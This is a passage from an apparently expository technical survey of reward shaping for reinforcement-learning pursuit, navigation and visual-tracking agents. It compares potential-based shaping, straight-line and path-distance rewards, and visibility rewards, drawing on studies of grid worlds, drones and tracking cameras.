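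There is less agreement about how to handle time limits. Grześ recommends setting Φ to zero when an episode ends at its time limit, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged at the time limit and accept a small error. With their 324 steps and γ = 0.99, about 4% of the final potential remains after discounting. But with the 250 steps and γ = 0.999 that Louette and colleagues use in the walled arena, 78% would remain, and a pursuer could keep it by hovering beside the evader until time ran out.

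When an episode runs out of time, the right value of Φ at the last state probably depends on why the time limit exists. If running out of time counts as failure in the task, the episode is over and Φ should be zero. If the designer cuts long episodes short only for convenience, many algorithms estimate the return that would have followed the last state. That estimate already has Φ subtracted from it, so the last state should keep its potential.

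### Several learners at once

When the evader learns too, the pursuer's best policy depends on what the evader does. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. Lu and colleagues also proved this, and showed that each player can have its own private potential. The rule about final states still applies. Grześ constructs a game in which a large potential on a final state creates a new equilibrium.

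Shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game in which the first player chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky route, two players who pick the same action get 10 points, and two who pick different actions lose 10. They trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of several rewards:

- Without shaping, the agents settled on the 10-point outcome 72% of the time.
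- With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so every time.
- With a potential that favoured the losing state, they never did, and ended up on the safe route instead.

Even the bad potential couldn't make losing 10 points a stable outcome, because the first player always does better by switching to the safe route. A bonus for entering the losing state did make that outcome stable when it wasn't potential-based, and agents trained with it learned to miscoordinate. In a pursuit game, then, a potential can't add a bad equilibrium, but it can steer both players towards a worse one that already exists.

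### The same effect as a better first guess

Many learning algorithms maintain Q-values, running estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values and leaving the reward unchanged.

The first step of the four-step chase shows why. The potential rises from 2 to 4, γ is 0.9 and the task reward is zero. A shaped learner whose Q-values all start at zero receives a reward of 1.6, so its error is 1.6. An unshaped learner that starts each state's Q-values at Φ receives no reward, but it moves from a state it values at 2 to one it values at 4, so its error is 0.9 × 4 − 2, which is also 1.6. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and by induction they continue to do so as long as they have the same experiences.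 Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that compares actions will choose in the same way for both learners.

A potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which experience gradually overwrites. For small problems with a table of Q-values, Wiewiora suggests writing the guess into the table. A neural network has no such table, so pursuit designers supply the guess through the reward. The equivalence between shaping and initial values also requires a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, observed that the existing proofs assumed this. Müller and Kudenko report that a changing potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, but is no longer equivalent to setting initial values.

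Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a version for PPO, the algorithm that Louette and colleagues use, in which a second network called the critic estimates the return. Once the critic's estimates have dropped by exactly Φ, the shaping reward cancels out of every update, so shaping affects learning only before then. The cancellation is only approximate if the software rescales rewards during training, which is common.

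The ideal first guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. Nobody knows that value before training, but a rough estimate will do, and designers can use one to choose the size of Φ. In the toy example, a catch 20 steps away is worth 8.2 points and one 50 steps away is worth 6.1. If sighting the target typically shortens the chase from 50 steps to 20, the potential should be about 2 points higher when the seeker has the target in view.

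### The missing discount factor

Many pursuit rewards pay Φ(new) − Φ(old), without the γ. Louette and colleagues do this, and so does anyone who uses the two-sided progress term, which is the case Φ = −kd. The difference is easy to isolate:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \underbrace{\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{\text{potential-based shaping}} + \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')}_{\text{standing payment}}$$

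The first part is harmless by the theorem. The second is a small closeness term, which the agent collects at every step for being in a state with a high potential. Even an agent that spent forever in the best possible state would collect no more than

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi_{\max}\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \Phi_{\max}.$$

For the drone of Louette and colleagues, hovering half a metre from the evader gives a potential of 1.10. The extra reward from leaving out the γ is then 0.011 per step at γ = 0.99, which is more than the time penalty of 0.004, and 0.0011 at γ = 0.999, which is less. Its discounted total stays below 1.10 in both cases, while a catch earns 10 points. In the toy example, waiting became attractive once the reward for closeness exceeded $R(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the capture bonus. Here that reward is $(1-\gamma)\Phi$, so the condition reduces to Φ > R. Leaving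 out the γ should therefore not cause loitering as long as the largest potential is well below the capture bonus. If Φ is negative, as with −kd, the extra reward becomes a mild penalty for being far away.

One reason to leave out γ is that, with a positive Φ, the exact formula penalises an agent for standing still and even for slow progress. Müller and Kudenko show that an increase in potential smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ earns a negative reward. Under the drone's potential with γ = 0.99, this would apply to any approach slower than about 5 millimetres a step, or 13 centimetres a second. A pursuer that was right to approach slowly would be penalised, and would recover the loss only through the value of later states. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes skip the discount. They give up the exact guarantee, but the resulting loss has a known upper bound.

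### A potential for seeing the target

The same construction works for visibility. Let Φ be $c$ when the target is in view and 0 when it isn't. The agent then receives $\gamma c$ for finding the target, $-c$ for losing it, and $-(1-\gamma)c$ for each step it keeps the target in view.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent looks away for one step and then back. It loses $c$ and regains $0.99c$ a step later, for a discounted total of $-0.0199c$. Watching for both steps would give the same total, so the agent gains nothing by looking away or by staring.

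The next table compares this potential with a reward of $c$ for every step the target is in view. The target starts out of view, the episode lasts 200 steps without a catch, and Φ returns to zero at the end.

| Behaviour | $c$ per step in view | Potential | Potential without the γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the target throughout | 86.6c | 0 | 0.86c |
| Looks at it on every second step | 43.5c | 0 | 0.44c |
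| Never sees it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Despite the zeros in the third column, the potential affects learning through the timing of its rewards. The agent gets almost all of $c$ when it finds the target and the penalties that cancel it later, so training reinforces the turn that brought the target into view.

The visibility term of Louette and colleagues is a per-step reward, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not cover it. An agent that watches the target perfectly for a whole episode receives the maximum of 0.02 per step, which totals 1.8 points after discounting at γ = 0.99 and 4.4 at γ = 0.999. Both totals are below the 10 points for a catch only because the designers chose a small coefficient.

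### How the method has fared

Early successes came mostly from grid worlds. Ng, Harada and Russell placed an agent in one corner of a grid and the goal in the opposite corner, and the agent's moves went astray a fifth of the time. Their potential was minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the stray moves. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) say that this greatly improved training efficiency, but that such a potential requires knowledge of the task that designers often don't have.

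In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a harder problem, training a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They added three shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and leg symmetry, either as plain per-step rewards or in potential-based form. They trained each version ten times. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but the variance between its runs was about half as large (0.95, against 1.91 for the plain terms and 2.03 with no shaping).

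The bigger difference appeared when they multiplied the shaping weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. The potential-based terms were robust to this, but large plain weights made the robot prioritise posture over running. Body height shows the same effect on a small scale. With a target of 0.60 metres, the robot ran at 0.596 metres under the plain reward and 0.639 under the potential-based one. The plain reward had become part of the task, so the robot kept close to the target, whereas the potential-based reward guided it early in training but left it free to run at the height that suited it.

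Jeon and colleagues left out the γ as well, because including it made training unstable. Robots trained without any shaping developed an inward-turned gait that often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this gait. If potential-based shaping barely changes the best policy, it must have helped by leading the learner past that poor gait.

Adamczyk and colleagues removed the need to design Φ by setting it to the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale factor. This improved the median score across 40 Atari games, with the best results at a scale of about 2. Their convergence proof covers positive scales only up to $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99, far below the scale that worked best. Their game-by-game comparison also uses the best scale for each game, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than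 it is.

Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the true optimal values as its potential. The agent quickly found good routes when its Q-values started at zero, but it hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. At 1, every untried action looks better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, the agent can fixate on the first mediocre action it tries. To compensate, they recommend adding a constant to Φ in all non-final states. The constant doesn't change the best policy, but it adds a one-off reward or penalty to the final step, which can push the agent towards or away from every possible ending, including the catch. In the 2026 grid tests of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, potentials with the same guarantee ranged from clearly helpful to harmful, depending on how they measured distance.

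### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem is about the best policy, which a learner may never find. A potential that rises towards a wall could leave the toy seeker idling there, as the 0.02 bonus did. The theorem also doesn't limit what happens during training. A pursuer can crash thousands of times before it learns a policy that never crashes, which is tolerable in a simulator but not with a real drone.

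Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. If the agent also receives the capture bonus for head-on collisions, and ramming is the quickest way to get it, no choice of Φ will make a gentler catch the better policy.

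## How distance rewards mislead a learner among walls and hazards

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whichever distance measure it uses, but the choice affects how fast an agent learns and how often it crashes while learning. Many designers use the straight-line distance from the agent to its target, which a simulator can compute from their coordinates, but in a room with interior walls that line often passes through a wall.

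### One wall, two distances

In the map below, a seeker starts in the top left corner and the target is in the top right corner. A wall fills the middle column except for a gap at the bottom. Each open cell shows the straight-line distance to the target, followed by the number of moves needed to reach it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4.0 / 10 (seeker) | 3.0 / 9 | wall | 1.0 / 1 | 0 / 0 (target) |
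| Row 2 | 4.1 / 9 | 3.2 / 8 | wall | 1.4 / 2 | 1.0 / 1 |
| Row 3 | 4.5 / 8 | 3.6 / 7 | wall | 2.2 / 3 | 2.0 / 2 |
| Row 4 | 5.0 / 7 | 4.2 / 6 | 3.6 / 5 | 3.2 / 4 | 3.0 / 3 |

One step to the right cuts the seeker's straight-line distance from 4 to 3 and puts it against the wall. Every move from there increases the distance. To get out, the seeker has to walk down three cells to the gap, which raises the distance to 4.2, and it doesn't get closer than 3 until its sixth step from the wall. A two-sided progress term that gives one point for each cell of distance closed, and subtracts one for each cell added, gives the seeker 1 point for walking up to the wall, takes away 1.2 on the way down to the gap, and gives it 4.2 over the rest of the route. A learner that has never been through the gap has experienced the loss from leaving the wall but not the larger gain that follows.

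The second number in each cell is the path distance, also called the geodesic distance. Breadth-first search computes it by labelling the target 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable cell has a number. Dijkstra's algorithm does the same when moves have different weights, and A* is a faster variant for finding a route between two points. On this map, the path distance falls by one at every step of the route, including the three steps down along the wall.

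The search needs a map of the walls, which a simulator has during training. It has to be repeated whenever the target changes cells, unless the designer runs it in advance for every possible target cell and stores the results. On a 20-by-20 grid, that means at most 400 short searches.

Simulated drones are misled in the same way. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier system that had been rewarded for straight-line progress in mazes, rooms and pillar forests. In 53% of the flights that ran out of time, the drone had cut the straight-line distance to its goal by more than a fifth but the path distance by less than a fifth. It reached the goal in 60% of all flights, but in only 23% of those where the shortest route was at least twice as long as the straight line.

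### A controlled comparison on two grids

Most earlier comparisons of the two distances didn't use the exact potential-based formula, so it was hard to tell whether a failure came from the distance or from the form of the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward. Their agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid between opposite corners, which takes at least 12 moves. In one task, a wall with a single gap lies across the grid. In the other, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, minus a deduction that grows with each step and reaches 0.9 at the 324-step limit.

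The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells from its own viewpoint. Each of the two potentials is minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it equals −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One uses straight-line distance, and the other uses path distance, which treats lava as impassable. During training, the reward was computed from the full map, which the agent never saw.

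Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered the study, committing to the comparisons and statistical tests before running them. They trained ten agents for each combination of task, view and reward, 160 in all, for 3 million steps each. Their main measure is the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the success rate averaged over training. It ranges from 0 for an agent that never learns to 1 for one that succeeds from the start.

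| Reward | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (goal only) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| One-sided straight-line bonus | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

On the lava task, path distance beat straight-line distance by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller one (p = 0.014 and 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also beat the sparse reward, by 0.27 and 0.35, though the first difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499). Straight-line distance did not beat the sparse reward with either view.

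The agents' failures suggest why path distance helped. Late in training with the larger view, agents with the sparse reward died in about 2% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%. In 88% of those timeouts, they had not crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid lava but not to find the gap. The path potential rises along the whole route to the gap, and agents with that potential timed out on the near side of the lava in 6% of episodes, compared with 23% for the straight-line potential.

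On the wall task with the larger view, agents learned so quickly from the sparse reward that shaping could add almost nothing. With the smaller view, straight-line shaping slowed learning, lowering the average from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). The path potential averaged even lower, at 0.65, mostly because three runs never learned.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had also predicted that shaping would help more when the agent saw less. They counted the steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal and detected no effect. The intervals were wide, and this stretch is only 6 to 14 steps long, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

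### Why stepping into lava pays at once

Shaping made the agents die more often early in training. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |

Part of the explanation is the rule that Φ must be zero at terminal states. Both potentials are negative everywhere else, so any step that ends the episode raises Φ to zero, and the agent receives the whole rise as a reward. Suppose it stands next to the lava at a point where Φ is −0.5, halfway to the goal. With γ = 0.99, its options on the next step are worth the following amounts of shaping reward:

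| Next step | Straight-line potential | Path potential |
|---|---|---|
| Into the lava | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Best possible step towards the goal | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Turning on the spot | +0.005 | +0.005 |

Stepping into the lava earns at least four times as much as the best step forward. Dying is still not the best policy, because the discounted shaping rewards from this cell onwards add up to about 0.5 whatever the agent does. If the agent steps into the lava, it receives that sum immediately. If it stands still, it receives 0.005 a step, and the total approaches 0.5 only over several hundred steps. If it walks to the goal, it receives the sum gradually and gets the task reward as well.

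A fully trained critic would already predict about 0.5 from this cell, so the result of the lava step would match its prediction. Early in training, the critic predicts roughly zero. The 0.5 then exceeds the prediction, so the algorithm makes the step that produced it more probable.

This can't fully explain the deaths, since the path potential offers the same windfall and led to fewer of them. The difference is likely because straight-line distance rewards the agent for approaching the lava at whatever point faces the goal and then for going further, while path distance rewards it for moving along the line to the gap.

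Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to fix the problem by lowering the potential of every cell next to lava, using the straight-line potential and the larger view, but this had no detectable effect on learning. The early death rate was 0.563. The formula suggests two reasons. First, an agent that steps into the lava gets the deduction back, because Φ still rises to zero, so the reward for dying is even higher than before. Second, the gap has lava beside it, so the deduction also applies to the only way through.

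The lava task itself has no penalty for dying. Adding a crash penalty to the task reward would make stepping into the hazard lose points from every cell, provided the penalty is larger than the biggest refund the potential can produce. A pursuer whose potential is minus its distance to the evader in metres gets a larger refund the farther from the evader it crashes. At 10 metres the refund is 10 points, which would exactly cancel a ten-point crash penalty.

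### Loops, and a repair that failed

None of the 20 runs with a one-sided bonus learned either task. As with the bicycle, every loop earns some reward under this bonus. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and can be worth about 2.0 points after discounting, while the goal is worth less than 1. When these agents always took their most probable action, they went in loops in at least 99.7% of episodes. However, they died in the lava in only 8% of early episodes.

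The path potential can't reward loops in this way, but three of its ten runs on the wall task with the 5×5 view still ended in loops, with almost every episode running to the 324-step limit. The other seven runs ended with success rates between 0.94 and 1.00, and all ten runs with the sparse reward learned the task.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the small reward for standing still caused the failures. When the potential is negative, the factor γ gives the agent a little reward at every step, which grows with its distance from the goal. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected between 2.51 and 2.77 points before discounting, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. Discounting removes this advantage from the objective, but a learning algorithm that works from short stretches of experience and rescales its rewards may still respond to it.

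They tested the idea with the kind of constant shift that Müller and Kudenko recommend, adding 1 to the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Agents still looped about as often, two of ten runs never learned, and the average score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 before the shift. The shift also penalized the final step into the goal by about 0.92 points, which cancels nearly all of the task reward for a quick success.

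The cause is unknown, and the study didn't test either of two possible explanations. One is that the critic has to learn values that depend on the agent's position on the whole map, which it can't infer from a 5×5 patch. The other is that the software automatically rescales rewards.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar list other limits. They used one algorithm with one set of default settings, two small grids, ten runs per condition and agents without memory. They chose the shifted-potential test after seeing the loops, so that test is exploratory, as are the death rates. Because they computed the path potential from a map that the agent never saw, the benefit could come from the extra information as much as from the shaping. Giving path distance directly to the critic would separate the two effects. The experiments also don't test pursuit, because the goal in these grids never moves.

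### Getting out of the trap without a map

A real environment may have no map to search, and some tasks have no paths in the ordinary sense. In one such task, Trott and colleagues, whose maze agent settled in a corridor under a straight-line distance reward, had an agent copy a picture by switching pixels on and off on a 13-by-13 grid. Its reward was based on the number of wrong pixels. Early random switching mostly made the picture worse, so the agent learned never to switch a pixel.

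Their remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, uses the learner's own failures to locate the trap. The agent attempts each episode twice, with the same start and goal. Each attempt then treats the other's end point as an anti-goal $\bar g$, a place to stay away from. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt that ends in state $s$ earns

$$r' = \min\left[0,\ -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\right],$$

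where $d(s, g)$ is the distance to the goal and $d(s, \bar g)$ the distance to the anti-goal. The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt succeeded, or if the two ended within a set distance of each other.

On the small map above, suppose attempt A ends against the wall at the top of column 2, and its partner, attempt B, ends at the bottom of that column beside the gap. In another pair, attempt C ends where it started, and its partner ends where A did.

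| Attempt | Ends | Plain reward (minus the distance) | Sibling Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | against the wall | −3.0 | ignored |
| B | beside the gap | −4.2 | −4.2 + 3.0 = −1.2 |
| C | at the start | −4.0 | −4.0 + 1.0 = −3.0 |

The plain reward ranks B last, although B is the closest of the three to a solution. Sibling Rivalry ranks it above C and stops reinforcing A. (The example assumes that the set distance is less than one cell, since C and its partner would otherwise count as close together.)

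With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five training runs, both in the maze and in a U-shaped course for a simulated four-legged robot. Two methods that learn from the sparse reward, one based on curiosity and one on relabelling failures as successes at other goals, each found the maze's goal in one run of five. Sibling Rivalry is sensitive to the set distance, though. In the 10-by-10 maze, low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values sent it back to the same corridor. The range of good values also shrinks as the detour gets longer. The method assumes that the designer can repeat an episode with the same goal, which is harder when the goal is an evader that reacts to the pursuer.

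In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained agents to maximise the highest reward in an episode, discounted for delay, instead of the sum of rewards. Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by staying in a good spot, because it already has credit for the best reward so far. Like the closest-approach bonus, the method only works if the policy can observe the best reward so far. In their mazes, rewards based on path distance generally worked better than those based on straight-line distance. When they gave the path reward only in every second, third or fourth cell, standard algorithms tended to settle in a rewarded cell short of the goal, while the new versions still learned.

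An agent can also learn a distance from experience, but a learned distance can have the same fault. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied agents that represent states and goals as points and use the distance between them as a measure of how hard the goal is to reach. When these points lay in ordinary flat space, the learned values tended to direct the agent into the wall of a U-shaped maze. Simulated humanoids tried to climb over walls instead of following the corridor.

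Klein and colleagues replaced flat space with hyperbolic space, where distances behave more like those along the branches of a tree. The learned distances then tracked route length better. In one humanoid maze, a 64-layer hyperbolic network outperformed an ordinary 1,024-layer one and trained more than 12 times faster.

### Path distance in flight and in pursuit

The largest gap between the two distances comes from fast drones. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that sees a depth image and has a recurrent memory. Before training, they ran Dijkstra's algorithm on each scene, which gave every position a cost $V$. The navigation reward at each step was

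$$r_t = \lambda \cdot \text{clip}\left(V_{t-1} - V_t,\ -C,\ C\right),$$

a two-sided progress term with weight $\lambda$ whose size can't exceed $\lambda C$. They then tested the policies in eight unfamiliar scenes full of cylinders, frames and thin poles, with 50 flights per scene. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 5 metres of the goal.

| Target speed | Straight-line reward | Dijkstra reward |
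|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

At 3 metres per second the difference was modest, but at 9 the straight-line policy never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness, because the policy heads for the goal and gets trapped in U-shaped obstacles. A fast drone also has less time to correct a bad heading. Khabibullaev and Dandekar caution that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the distance from that of the reward's form. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large and this consistent across speeds.

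The clipping could in principle again let a drone collect reward by repeatedly retreating and returning. If it retreats fast enough for the penalty to be clipped, then returns slowly, it loses less than it regains. This probably matters little, because at 100 decisions a second even the fastest drone moves only about 9 centimetres per step. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem in their own reward by capping only the gains.

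*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) uses a map of arrival times to the goal for a similar purpose. Its policy succeeded in 86% of simulated flights around large walls and dead ends, and then flew 589 metres outdoors without a collision.

Path distance doesn't always help, however. When Gao and colleagues replaced only the straight-line reward in the earlier drone system with a path-based one, success fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. The new reward used a map that the drone built as it flew, so the path distance jumped whenever the camera revealed a wall that blocked the expected route. The policy didn't receive the map, so nothing in its input accounted for these jumps. Once they gave the policy the map and also used it in the simulated experience from which the policy learned, success rose to 90.3%.

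They suspect that a path reward helps only if the agent receives the map as an input. This resembles one of the candidate explanations for why the grid agents looped. A map can't be a general requirement, because the lava agents and the drones of Zhang and colleagues benefited from path rewards without one. Those rewards used the true layout, though, which didn't change during an episode.

The closest test to search and pursuit is Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments*. Three simulated pursuers, each able to see 2 metres, hunt an evader that can move slightly faster than they can. While they search, a planner assigns each pursuer a place to explore, and any pursuer that sees the evader chases it. An A* search on each pursuer's own map finds the path to its current destination. The reward is potential-based, with the potential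 Φ equal to minus the path length, and the policy also receives an arrow pointing along the path.

The comparison version used straight lines for both the reward and the arrow. On the 10-by-10-metre training map, both versions caught the evader every time. On unfamiliar maps with more obstacles, the path-guided version caught it more often than the straight-line version: 98% versus 84% of the time at 15 by 15 metres, and 54% versus 48% at 20 by 20.

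A designer who tested only on the training map would have seen no reason to prefer path distance. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reward, because the arrow changed too, and an arrow that points into a wall puts a pursuer at a disadvantage whatever its reward. The result on the largest map is also weak. If each rate came from 100 episodes, its six-point difference could easily be due to chance, unlike the 14-point difference on the middle map.

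## Rewards for keeping the target in view

Walls block sight as well as movement. A pursuer that loses sight of its target has to guess where to go next, so many designers also reward it for keeping the target in view. But "in view" can mean several things, and rewards with similar descriptions can give quite different scores for the same hidden target.

### How a simulator decides what is in view

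A simulator knows where everything is, so it can work out visibility from geometry. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the position of the camera, $\mathbf{q}$ the position of the target, and $\mathbf{f}$ a unit vector along the camera's axis. The angle between the axis and the target is

$$\rho = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p})}{\lVert\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p}\rVert}\right).$$

The target lies inside the field-of-view cone if $\rho$ is no more than half the camera's viewing angle and the target is within range. For the line-of-sight test, the simulator draws a straight line from the camera to the target and checks whether it hits an obstacle. One line to the target's centre will miss an arm sticking out from behind a pillar, so some designers have the simulator mark the target's pixels in the rendered image and count those instead. Designers can also use the image to measure the target's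 apparent size, usually as the share of the frame inside its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the target.

The simplest visibility term gives a reward of $c\,v$ at each step, where $v$ is 1 if the target passes all of these tests and 0 otherwise. An angular decay also rewards keeping the target near the centre of the view. Louette and colleagues use $c\,v\,e^{-\rho}$ for their pursuit drone, and racing drones often use a fourth power, $c\,e^{-\rho^4}$. The table shows the share of the full reward that each version gives, with angles converted to radians and a camera that sees 120 degrees, like the pursuit drone's.

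| Angle from the axis | Flag | $v\,e^{-\rho}$ | $e^{-\rho^4}$ | Straight-line fall to 0 at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 60° (edge of the view) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

A flag gives the agent no reason to centre a target that is about to leave the frame. The plain exponential is steepest at the centre and reduces the reward by 16% for an error of 10 degrees. The fourth power reduces the reward only slightly for errors up to about 30 degrees and then drops quickly, which suits a drone that has to tilt and turn as it flies. None of these rewards helps much with search, because an agent facing the wrong way gets zero, or nearly zero, whichever way it turns, until the target happens to enter the view.

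### Following at a set distance

In active tracking, following the target is the whole task, and there is no catch. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained trackers in the video game Doom and in a more realistic simulator with the reward

$$r = A - \left(\frac{\sqrt{x^2 + (y-d)^2}}{c} + \lambda\lvert\omega\rvert\right).$$

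Here $x$ is how far the target is to the tracker's right, $y$ is how far it is in front, and $\omega$ is the target's orientation relative to the tracker. The tracker earns the maximum, $A$, when the target is straight ahead at distance $d$ and not rotated. The reward drops to zero when the target is a distance $cA$ from that ideal spot, and is negative beyond that. Being too close to the target therefore reduces the reward as much as being too far away by the same distance.

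The simulator computes the reward from positions, not from the image, which is the tracker's only input. The reward therefore still improves as the tracker turns back towards a target that has left the frame. In one test, the target turned sharply out of view, and the tracker kept turning right for about 20 frames until it found the target again. Luo and colleagues credit this to the tracker's recurrent memory. Without that memory, its average score on the standard test map fell from 2,547 to 1,522, out of a possible 3,000.

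Devo, Dionigi and Costante (2020), in *Enhancing Continuous Control of Mobile Robots for End-to-End Visual Active Tracking*, multiply a distance score by an angle score instead:

$$r = A\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lvert d_t - d^*\rvert}{d_{\max}}\right)\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lvert\theta_t - \theta^*\rvert}{\theta_{\max}}\right)$$

The starred values are the desired distance and angle. Because the reward multiplies the two scores, a tracker can't make up for facing the wrong way by keeping the right distance. However, the reward is zero wherever either score is zero, and the paper's tracker sometimes starts an episode with the target out of view. A scripted tracking rule helped it early in training.

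Apparent size matters most for a camera that can zoom. In *Eagle*, Sandha, Balaji and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for a fixed camera that pans, tilts and zooms. The reward multiplies how well the camera centres the target by the share of the image the target fills. This product falls to 30% of its value if the frame cuts off part of the target, and each camera movement subtracts 0.01. If the target isn't in the image, the controller loses 10 points.

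Losing the target for one frame incurs that penalty, which cancels the reward from more than 40 good frames, each worth roughly 0.23 points at the centring and size that the trained controllers typically achieved. Zooming in raises the size score but leaves less margin if the target swerves. Controllers trained in harder scenes zoomed in less, and a car filled 27% of the image on average instead of 31%. Sandha and colleagues suggest that the controllers learned to do this to cope with varied vehicles and obstructions, and the large penalty strongly favoured it.

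### Hidden behind an obstacle, or outside the frame

A target can be missing from the camera's image because the camera points the wrong way or because something blocks the view. Reward designs differ in whether they penalize these two failures equally.

| Design | Target in clear view | Camera on target, obstacle in between | Target outside the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit drone with a visibility flag | up to +0.02 | 0 | 0 |
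| Fixed cameras working as a team | up to +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Eagle's zoom camera | above 0, at most 1 | apparently the same as in clear view | −10 |
| Doom tracker | up to $A$ | same as in clear view | falls with distance from the ideal spot |
| Distance score times angle score | up to $A$ | same as in clear view | 0 beyond a set angle |

The second row comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Pose-Assisted Multi-Camera Collaboration for Active Object Tracking*. Four cameras follow a person around a room full of obstacles, and each receives a direction reward of

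$$R_d = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha_{\max}} - \dfrac{\Delta\beta}{\beta_{\max}} & \text{if the target is visible} \\ 0 & \text{if an obstacle hides it} \\ -1 & \text{if it is outside the view} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ are the vertical and horizontal pointing errors. A second reward, for choosing the right zoom, applies only while the target is visible.

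A camera that keeps pointing at a hidden person scores one point more per step than a camera that looks elsewhere. This reward is meant to encourage that behavior, while the flag in the first row gives no reward for it. Both choices make sense for their agents. A fixed camera can't go around the obstacle, so the best it can do is to be pointing the right way when the person reappears. A pursuer can fly around the wall, and its designer wants it to do so.

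To earn the extra point, a camera needs information about where the hidden person is. In Li and colleagues' system, each camera shares its position and direction with the others. When a camera loses the target, it switches to a second controller that uses this shared information to choose where to point. With this system, the cameras had the target within their view 85% of the time, against 58% for cameras working alone, and the average pointing error fell from 31 degrees to 9. The experiment changed the information available to the cameras, so it doesn't show how much the three-way reward contributed.

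The formula would need care on a moving agent, because a visible target scores close to −1 when both pointing errors are near their maximum, while a hidden one scores 0. Unlike a fixed camera, such an agent might raise its reward by putting an obstacle between itself and a badly framed target.

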